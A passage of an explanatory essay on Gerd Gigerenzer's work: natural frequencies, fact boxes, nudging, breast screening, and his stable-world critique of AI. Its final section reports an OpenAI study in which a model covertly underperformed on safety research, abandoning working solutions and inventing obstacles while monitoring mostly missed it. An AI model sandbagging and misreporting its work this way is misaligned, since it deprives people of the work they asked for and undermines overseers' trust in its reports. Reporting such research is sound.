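Gigerenzer's usual example is mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer. Of the women who come for screening, 1% have breast cancer. The probability of testing positive is 90% for a woman who has it and 9% for a woman who does not. What is the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer?

With these percentages, one has to use Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a cause after one has seen the evidence:

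(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

Gigerenzer's alternative is natural frequencies, which means counting cases in a single group of people:

- Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of these test positive.
- Of the 990 women without breast cancer, about 89 test positive.

So 98 women test positive and 9 of them have cancer, which is again about 9%. The calculation is shorter because the counts already include the base rate. Counts that leave it out would not help in the same way. If the second version said that 900 of every 1,000 women with cancer and 90 of every 1,000 women without it test positive, the reader would still have to work out how large each group is.

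Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who introduced natural frequencies in 1995, argued that this format suits the mind because people have always learned about risks by encountering one case after another. Other psychologists prefer Kahneman and Tversky's explanation from the Linda debate, that counts show which group is part of which. Both sides now largely agree that making this relationship clear matters more than using counts.

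### Do natural frequencies help?

In their 1995 experiments, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked students to solve problems like this one without teaching them how. The students got 16% right when the information was given as probabilities and 46% right when it was given as natural frequencies.

Many researchers repeated the comparison, and in 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 papers with 9,611 participants. On average, 4% of people solved the problems when the numbers were given as probabilities, and 24% when they were given as natural frequencies. The format clearly helps, but about three quarters of people still get the answer wrong. McDowell and Jacobs have both worked with Gigerenzer, so these figures don't come from hostile critics.

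Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that many people had turned the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. They blame school mathematics, which trains pupils to calculate with probabilities and leaves some thinking that counting is not proper mathematics. If this is right, better teaching could raise the share of people who solve the problems above 24%.

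Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that among 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. This is a problem for a centre that aims to reach everyone, because the people who most need a clearer format may gain least from it.

### Teaching doctors

Gigerenzer began to study doctors after reading an informal survey by David Eddy, an American expert on health policy. Eddy had asked doctors to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. The answer was about 8%, but about 95 out of 100 doctors said it was around 75%. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer then tested German doctors on several diseases. They gave 24 of the doctors information about a bowel cancer screening test as probabilities, and asked how likely it was that a patient with a positive result had cancer. The estimates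 ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one doctor was right. When the information was given as natural frequencies, most doctors understood the result.

In 2006 and 2007 Gigerenzer taught about 1,000 gynaecologists on courses organised by the drug company Bayer-Schering. At the start of one session he gave 160 of them the mammography problem in probabilities, with four answers to choose from: 90%, 81%, 10% and 1%. Only 21% chose 10%, fewer than one would expect if they had all guessed. He then taught them to translate probabilities into natural frequencies and gave them the problem again, still in probabilities. This time 87% were right. (In Gigerenzer, in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, the number of doctors is 150 and the training a one-hour lecture. In the podcast it lasted 90 minutes.)

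The improvement is too large to be due to chance, and it shows that doctors can learn the method quickly. But this was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the doctors answered the same question twice in one session. Gigerenzer complains that medical students forget Bayes's rule a few weeks after the exam. His result doesn't show whether the gynaecologists remembered natural frequencies for longer than that, or whether they explained test results better to their patients.

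Even so, the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews the evidence on treatments, and the British medicines regulator both recommend natural frequencies.

### Do fact boxes help?

By 2020 researchers had published 11 experiments on fact boxes, and the fact box did better than the alternative in every one. But most had compared it with material that contained different information, so it was unclear whether the table format or the content had made the difference. None of the researchers had committed in advance to a statistical test.

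Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, corrected both faults. They randomly assigned 2,305 people in the UK to read either a fact box or a text with the same content, about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults. Everyone answered 12 questions while they could still see the information. People with the fact box scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 65 of 100 people with the fact box did better than the average person with the text, compared with 50 if the format had made no difference. The benefit was similar for people who were good and bad with numbers, whereas the benefit of natural frequencies in Chapman and Liu's study differed between these groups.

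About six weeks later, when people had to answer from memory, the advantage had shrunk to 0.12 standard deviations. The fact box also did not change whether people would recommend the treatment to a relative, how well informed they felt or how much they trusted the information. Brick and his colleagues had predicted that decisions would stay the same, and a fact box is meant to inform people without pushing them either way. Still, the trial provides no evidence that people who understood more also decided better.

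McDowell worked at the Harding Center, and her co-authors worked at a Cambridge centre that shares its name with Harding's company, but they published their plan in advance and made their data public. There is less independent evidence in support of fact boxes. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* (2023) reports that a German guideline on health information made no clear recommendation on them because it found only two small randomised trials. The Harding Center is now working on randomised trials in health and social care, which could show whether the format also helps outside online surveys.

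### *Calculated Risks*, *Risk Savvy* and the quarrel over nudging

In *Calculated Risks*, Gigerenzer argues that people cling to an illusion of certainty, and that experts often encourage it because they don't understand the numbers themselves. For example, most of the AIDS counsellors he tested believed that a positive HIV test was always right. He thinks the main cause of this confusion is how people present the numbers, which is much easier to change than how people think.

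Some institutions did not want to change how they presented risk. Health leaflets often described the benefits of screening in relative risks, which look large, and the harms in absolute risks, which look small. Karl Lauterbach, who then advised the German health minister and later became health minister himself, defended the ministry's use of relative risks. According to Gigerenzer, Lauterbach said that the ministry informed the public as a whole and that doctors should tell individual women the absolute risks. Gigerenzer also recalls two officials at the US National Cancer Institute who praised his methods but would not adopt them, because a benefit of 0.1% would make worse headlines than one of 25%.

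*Risk Savvy* (2014) applies the argument to money, health and everyday fears. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gigerenzer estimates that about 1,600 of them died on the roads as a result. He believes anyone can learn to handle such risks, often with a simple rule. When Workman asked him for a single tip, he answered, "Don't buy financial products you don't understand."

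The book also explains why he dislikes nudging, which means steering people's choices by presenting the options in a particular way. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008). A common example is a company that enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Gigerenzer accepts that some nudges are useful but objects to nudging as a general policy, because it treats people as hopeless and lets governments herd them "like sheep". He would rather teach them, starting in primary school, and points out that even ten-year-olds can solve problems like the mammography one with natural frequencies. Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff call this approach boosting.

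Defenders of nudging reply that somebody always has to decide how to present a choice. A company with a pension plan must either enrol employees unless they opt out or leave them out unless they sign up, and employees remain free to choose either way. Sunstein also counts warnings and clear labels as nudges, and by that definition a fact box is a nudge too.

The research on natural frequencies partly supports both sides. The gynaecologists' results show that people can learn a skill that heuristics-and-biases research had made seem out of reach. But without training, most people fail even with the clearer format, and a pension default also works for people who never take a course. Gigerenzer's objection is stronger where people want different things, as with cancer screening, because no default can suit them all.

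### The dispute over breast screening

Gigerenzer told LMU in 2025 that breast screening "does not lengthen lives on average" but can lead to needless anxiety, biopsies and operations. He added that radiologists, clinics and manufacturers earn billions from the screening.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose advice shapes screening nationwide, disagrees. In April 2024 it recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74 because it concluded that the benefits moderately outweigh the harms.

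Part of the disagreement is about which deaths to count. In the randomised trials that Gigerenzer cites, about four of every 1,000 women without screening died of breast cancer within roughly ten years, compared with about three of every 1,000 with screening. Leaflets used to describe this as a 25% reduction. Gigerenzer looks instead at deaths from all causes, for which the trials have not shown a clear difference.

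The trials behind these figures included about 280,000 women, too few to reliably detect such a small effect on total deaths. If 50 of every 1,000 women die of any cause in ten years, a trial would need about 1.5 million women to have a good chance of detecting one death fewer per 1,000. Gigerenzer is right that nobody has shown that screening lengthens lives on average, and that "25%" gives most people an inflated idea of the benefit. But the trial evidence doesn't justify his flat statement that screening does not lengthen lives. A woman who knows the absolute numbers can reasonably choose to be screened or not.

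### Honours

In 2011 Gigerenzer received the German Psychology Prize and the Communicator Award, which the German Research Foundation and a donors' association give to researchers who explain their work to the public. The Association for the Study of Medical Education gave him its Henry Walton Prize in 2018, and the Society for Risk Analysis gave him its Distinguished Educator Award in 2021.

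## How did he come to write about AI, and how do his claims hold up?

Gigerenzer wrote about computers long before he wrote about AI. In the mid-1990s he and Daniel Goldstein took his idea that scientists turn their tools into theories and applied it to the belief that the mind works like a computer. Their paper, "Mind as Computer: Birth of a Metaphor", came out in 1996. Much of it was about Herbert Simon, who commented on the manuscript in letters and emails. Gigerenzer and Goldstein later published extracts from this correspondence in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

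### Simon's letters

Simon learned to program in the summer of 1954, and soon began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. He and Allen Newell then wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs by trial and error. It compared its current position with its goal and chose steps that reduced the difference. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argued that the theory came from the new tool, not from new data, and that most psychologists accepted it only once they had computers of their own. The early machines put people off. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in 1965–66, debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours a week that the computer was in use.

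The paper also traced the computer back to a group of people. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. A few famous mathematicians devised the formulas, seven or eight trained people prepared the work, and 70 to 80 unskilled workers only added and multiplied. Charles Babbage set out to replace the workers with machinery. Before Simon and Newell had the Logic Theorist running on a machine, they tested it by having Simon's wife, children and students each act as one part of the program. Simon wrote that he had never noticed the parallel with Prony and was delighted by it.

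He agreed with most of the argument ("right on!") but found it one-sided. He wrote that only people already wondering how humans process information could have seen the computer as a model of thinking. He also objected to the word "metaphor" because he regarded programs that simulate thought as theories in the same sense as the equations of physics.

Simon wanted to make computers intelligent by finding out which heuristics experts use and programming them in. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue drew little on Simon's research on chess masters, and one of its programmers said that it played "through sheer speed of calculation". Gigerenzer concluded that Simon's method was sound but that chess was the wrong problem for it.

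### Government advice and a robot doctor

Gigerenzer gave a keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2004. He later advised German public bodies on digital technology. According to his CV at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, he testified in 2010 to a parliamentary commission on the internet and digital society. From 2014 to 2018 he sat on the justice ministry's advisory council for consumer affairs. In 2018 he joined the law and ethics group of Lernende Systeme ("learning systems"), the research ministry's platform for AI.

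His first well-known piece on AI was favourable. Gigerenzer (2015) imagined a check-up with a robot doctor in *Robodoctors Could Provide Better Psychology, Not Just Technology*, an essay for the website Edge. He wrote that 70 to 80% of physicians don't understand health statistics, and that more than 90% of American doctors admit to ordering needless tests or treatments for fear of being sued. Many also lose money if they advise against a test. The robot doctor he imagined would have none of these problems and could take as much time as the patient needed.

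He saw that clinics might program the robot to maximise profit. But he hoped that patients, who tend to trust a human doctor blindly, would start to think for themselves when they faced a machine. He still worries about who programs the machine, but in his later work he is much less hopeful that people will question the machine.

### The stable-world principle

*Classification in the Wild* (2020), which he wrote with Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Özgür Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann, is about simple, transparent rules for classifying cases. One example is the fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, where the user can reach a decision after any question. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) mentions one such tree that predicted which banks failed in the 2008 crisis about as well as logistic regression, the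 usual statistical tool.

Gigerenzer took the argument to general readers in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World: Why Human Intelligence Still Beats Algorithms* (2022). Its central idea is the stable-world principle, which builds on his distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) states the principle that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations" with large amounts of data, while human intelligence "has evolved to deal with uncertainty", whether there are many data or few. So he expects AI to excel at chess and Go, but to struggle to predict epidemics, financial crises or whether a particular person will commit a crime.

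He also uses the principle to judge where Simon's plan could still work. He uses the term "psychological AI" for algorithms that people design from what psychologists know about the mind. He recommends it for problems that are ill-defined or change unexpectedly, and expects brute computing power to do better elsewhere. He accepts that this boundary may be wrong, because knowledge of the conditions that favour take-the-best has helped programs learn Tetris, a computer game with fixed rules.

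It isn't always clear whether a task counts as stable. An undated El Podcast interview, *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, lists translation beside chess as a stable task that suits AI. But languages change, and nobody has written down all their rules. If a task counts as stable once AI has mastered it, no AI success can contradict the principle. In 2000, Richard Cooper made much the same complaint about the adaptive toolbox.

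### Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. Google's engineers started with 50 million search queries, tried 450 million models and chose one with 45 variables. Its estimates closely matched the official figures for 2007–08. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, the model's estimates were too low for months. The engineers expanded it to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than half. Google shut the service down in 2015, after two more updates.

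Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues compared all of Google's estimates from March 2007 to August 2015 with a rule they called the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will be the same as last week's. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google by 0.38. Relative to the actual figure, the errors were 9% for the rule and 20% for Google.

This comparison makes the rule look slightly more accurate than it was. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revises its official figures after publishing them, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. When the team repeated the test with the first versions, the rule's error was 13% and Google's was still 20%. A regression with two parameters, which also used only the latest figure, had an error of 12%. The advantage therefore seems to come from having last week's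 official figure, which a forecaster can use without any psychology. The rule also depends on weekly counts of flu visits, so searches might still help somewhat in a country without them.

The economist Jennifer Castle accepted that the rule had beaten Google but disputed the explanation. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argued that the rule did better because it adapts quickly, and that complex models can adapt too. If flu visits jump from 2% to 4% of all visits and stay there, the rule is wrong by two percentage points once and then right, while a model built around the old average stays wrong until someone corrects it. But if flu doubles every week, the rule always predicts half the true figure. Castle warned that it "cannot hope to forecast" while an epidemic is growing exponentially, which is when a forecast matters most.

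In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), Gigerenzer and his co-authors answered with a second rule, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. If flu visits have gone from 1% to 2% to 4%, it predicts 6%. If the doubling continues to 8%, that is closer than the first rule's prediction of 4%, but still too low. On the actual flu data, the two rules did about equally well. Gigerenzer and his co-authors also accepted that complex and simple models each have "regions of superior performance" and said that researchers should map those regions. This is a more modest position than the subtitle of Gigerenzer's book.

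Gigerenzer reports two later studies that began to draw such a map for flu. In the first, four more complex models, including a neural network, predicted flu one or two weeks ahead no better than last week's figure did. At three to four weeks, the neural network was best. In the second, researchers forecast flu from February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted its usual pattern. The best method was one of the simplest, a running average that gives recent weeks more weight, and none of the others consistently beat last week's figure.

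The second study is good evidence for the stable-world principle. The first fits the principle less well, because the complex model won on forecasts a month ahead, which are more uncertain than forecasts a week ahead.

### Who beat the algorithms?

None of these comparisons tested people. The flu study had no human forecasters, and using last week's figure as the forecast is itself a simple algorithm. Most of Gigerenzer's evidence shows that simple algorithms can match complex ones, which is different from showing that human intelligence beats algorithms.

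His example from the courts makes the difference clear. American judges have to decide whether to release defendants before trial or demand bail, which can mean jail for those who can't pay. Goldstein and four colleagues used 165,000 cases to build a rule that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear. It uses only two of the 64 facts on file:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
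| Aged 18 to 20 | 3 |
| Aged 21 to 30 | 2 |
| Aged 31 to 50 | 1 |
| Failed to appear once before | 2 |
| Failed to appear twice or more | 3 |

The rule recommends releasing defendants who score below 3.5 points. A 25-year-old who has never missed a hearing scores 2, so the rule recommends release. With one missed hearing, the score is 4 and the rule recommends bail. The rule predicted as well as machine-learning models that used all 64 facts, and better than the judges. Gigerenzer considers it psychological AI because the researchers rounded the weights to whole numbers, as people round the time. But they had first used machine learning to select the facts and estimate the weights, so the psychological part is small.

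The case for using the rule is still strong. A defendant can check the sum, which nobody can do with COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables to predict reoffending. In this case people did match a complex algorithm, as COMPAS was no more accurate than untrained people whom researchers paid a small amount online.

Another of Gigerenzer's favourite examples is the historian Allan Lichtman's method of forecasting American presidential elections, which counts reasons for and against the party in power. Lichtman predicted Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when most polls and models did not. Gigerenzer and Goldstein credit the method with predicting every election but one since 1984, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit it with predicting all of them. In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost. Because there is only one election every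 four years, neither the earlier successes nor this failure proves much.

*How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* had readers outside psychology. Michael Laver, a political scientist, reviewed it for the journal *Society* (Laver (2024), in *Book review*), and Performative Bafflement, a blogger who used to lead data science teams, attacked it in *human relevances last gasp*. The blogger is rude about Gigerenzer but fairly asks whether people would do any better than AI. An algorithm that screens job applications makes mistakes, but so would a person who had to read ten thousand of them. It is not enough to show that AI does badly under uncertainty, since people may do worse.

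### Driverless cars

Gigerenzer's most specific prediction was about cars. Engineers distinguish Level 4 automation, in which a car drives itself within a limited area, from Level 5, in which it can do so anywhere. He wrote in the book that "there will be no self-driving cars (Level 5 automation)", and that cities would instead rebuild their roads to suit Level 4 cars, for example with wired highways that ban human drivers. In a piece for the AI company Fractal, he added that people might eventually lose the right to drive.

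His critic unfairly reads this as a claim that self-driving cars will never exist. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in limited areas, so they are Level 4, which he had said already existed. But he was wrong about what Level 4 would require. The taxis share ordinary streets with human drivers, who cause most of the crashes by hitting them from behind, according to the blog Performative Bafflement. The blog also cites studies in which Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 57% fewer police-reported crashes. On these figures, the algorithm handles city traffic, which is full of unpredictable people, better than human drivers do.

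### Superintelligence and the free coffeehouse

Gigerenzer thinks that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world both wrongly assume that algorithms will surpass humans at everything. He criticises researchers for seeing no limits to AI, including his old opponent Daniel Kahneman, who had written that we should "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible".

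In a 2022 interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, Gigerenzer argues against superintelligence on the grounds that a neural network is an elaborate form of regression. In his view, nobody would expect a statistical technique to turn into a superintelligence, however much computing power it had. He compares it to a car with millions of horsepower, which would be faster but "still a car".

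The comparison is circular. Calling a network a regression describes how engineers fit it to data, which doesn't by itself limit what the fitted network can do. Prony's workers could only add and multiply, yet together they calculated sines to 25 decimal places, more precisely than any mathematician had before.

He thinks the real danger comes from the people who own the technology. In the same interview, he compares social media funded by advertising to a coffeehouse that gives its coffee away. Its competitors go bankrupt, so everyone meets there. Microphones on the tables and cameras on the walls record every conversation, and salespeople keep interrupting with personalised offers. The salespeople are the coffeehouse's real customers. He would rather pay to use social media himself.

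He fears that this kind of surveillance leads to technological paternalism. In the book excerpt that Rowe (2025) published in *From the Page*, Gigerenzer defines this as government by algorithms, in which people let companies and states record what they do and trust that the records will make the world better. He quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who hoped that users would one day ask Google which job to take. This can happen even if the algorithms are bad, because people only have to follow them. Gigerenzer's remedy is again boosting, or teaching people enough to choose for themselves.

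### What he says now

Since ChatGPT appeared, Gigerenzer has changed his targets more than his argument. In August 2025 he told LMU that ChatGPT was "a statistical machine" and that stories about an all-powerful superintelligence distract people from actual problems. His example was Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. When Musk claimed that a genocide of white people was taking place in South Africa, users asked Grok about it. Its answers contradicted Musk at first but supported his claim the next day. Gigerenzer, who in 2022 had mostly blamed the advertising business, concluded that the danger comes not from AI but "from the ultrarich billionaires who control it".

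That December, on the EconTalk podcast, he discussed the limits of AI "in its current form" as a replacement for human intelligence and intuition, according to the podcast's summary (Roberts (2025), *In Defense of Intuition*). In April 2026 he spoke with Nahai (2026, *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*) about stable and unstable worlds, predictive policing and technological paternalism, all topics in the book, and about the influence of "tech oligarchs".

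AI has meanwhile got much better at hard problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Mathematics has fixed rules, so these successes are consistent with the stable-world principle. They are harder to reconcile with the faster-car analogy. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao judged that brute force, which Deep Blue relied on in chess, would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

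ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of the principle, because it puts AI models into environments they have never seen. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

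Gigerenzer's idea of uncertainty covers both situations that people don't fully know and situations that change unexpectedly. The models have clearly become better at handling the first kind, but a high score doesn't show that they can predict an epidemic or a financial crisis, where the past may be a poor guide even when it is well understood.

His warning about owners also finds support in a November 2026 interview with Iyad Rahwan, a director at Gigerenzer's former institute. In hpd's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* ("AI has become a defining force in our world"), Rahwan discussed the growing concentration of AI capability. He is more optimistic than Gigerenzer, though, and expects AI to speed up scientific discovery.

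But owners don't always get what they want from their models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this, and the company did not find the exact cause.

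The gap is small, and the model was not close to taking over anything. The drop was linked to its ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. But no billionaire had told the model to do this. Gigerenzer's view that AI "always depends on the people who develop and control it" leaves out the possibility that they do not fully control it.
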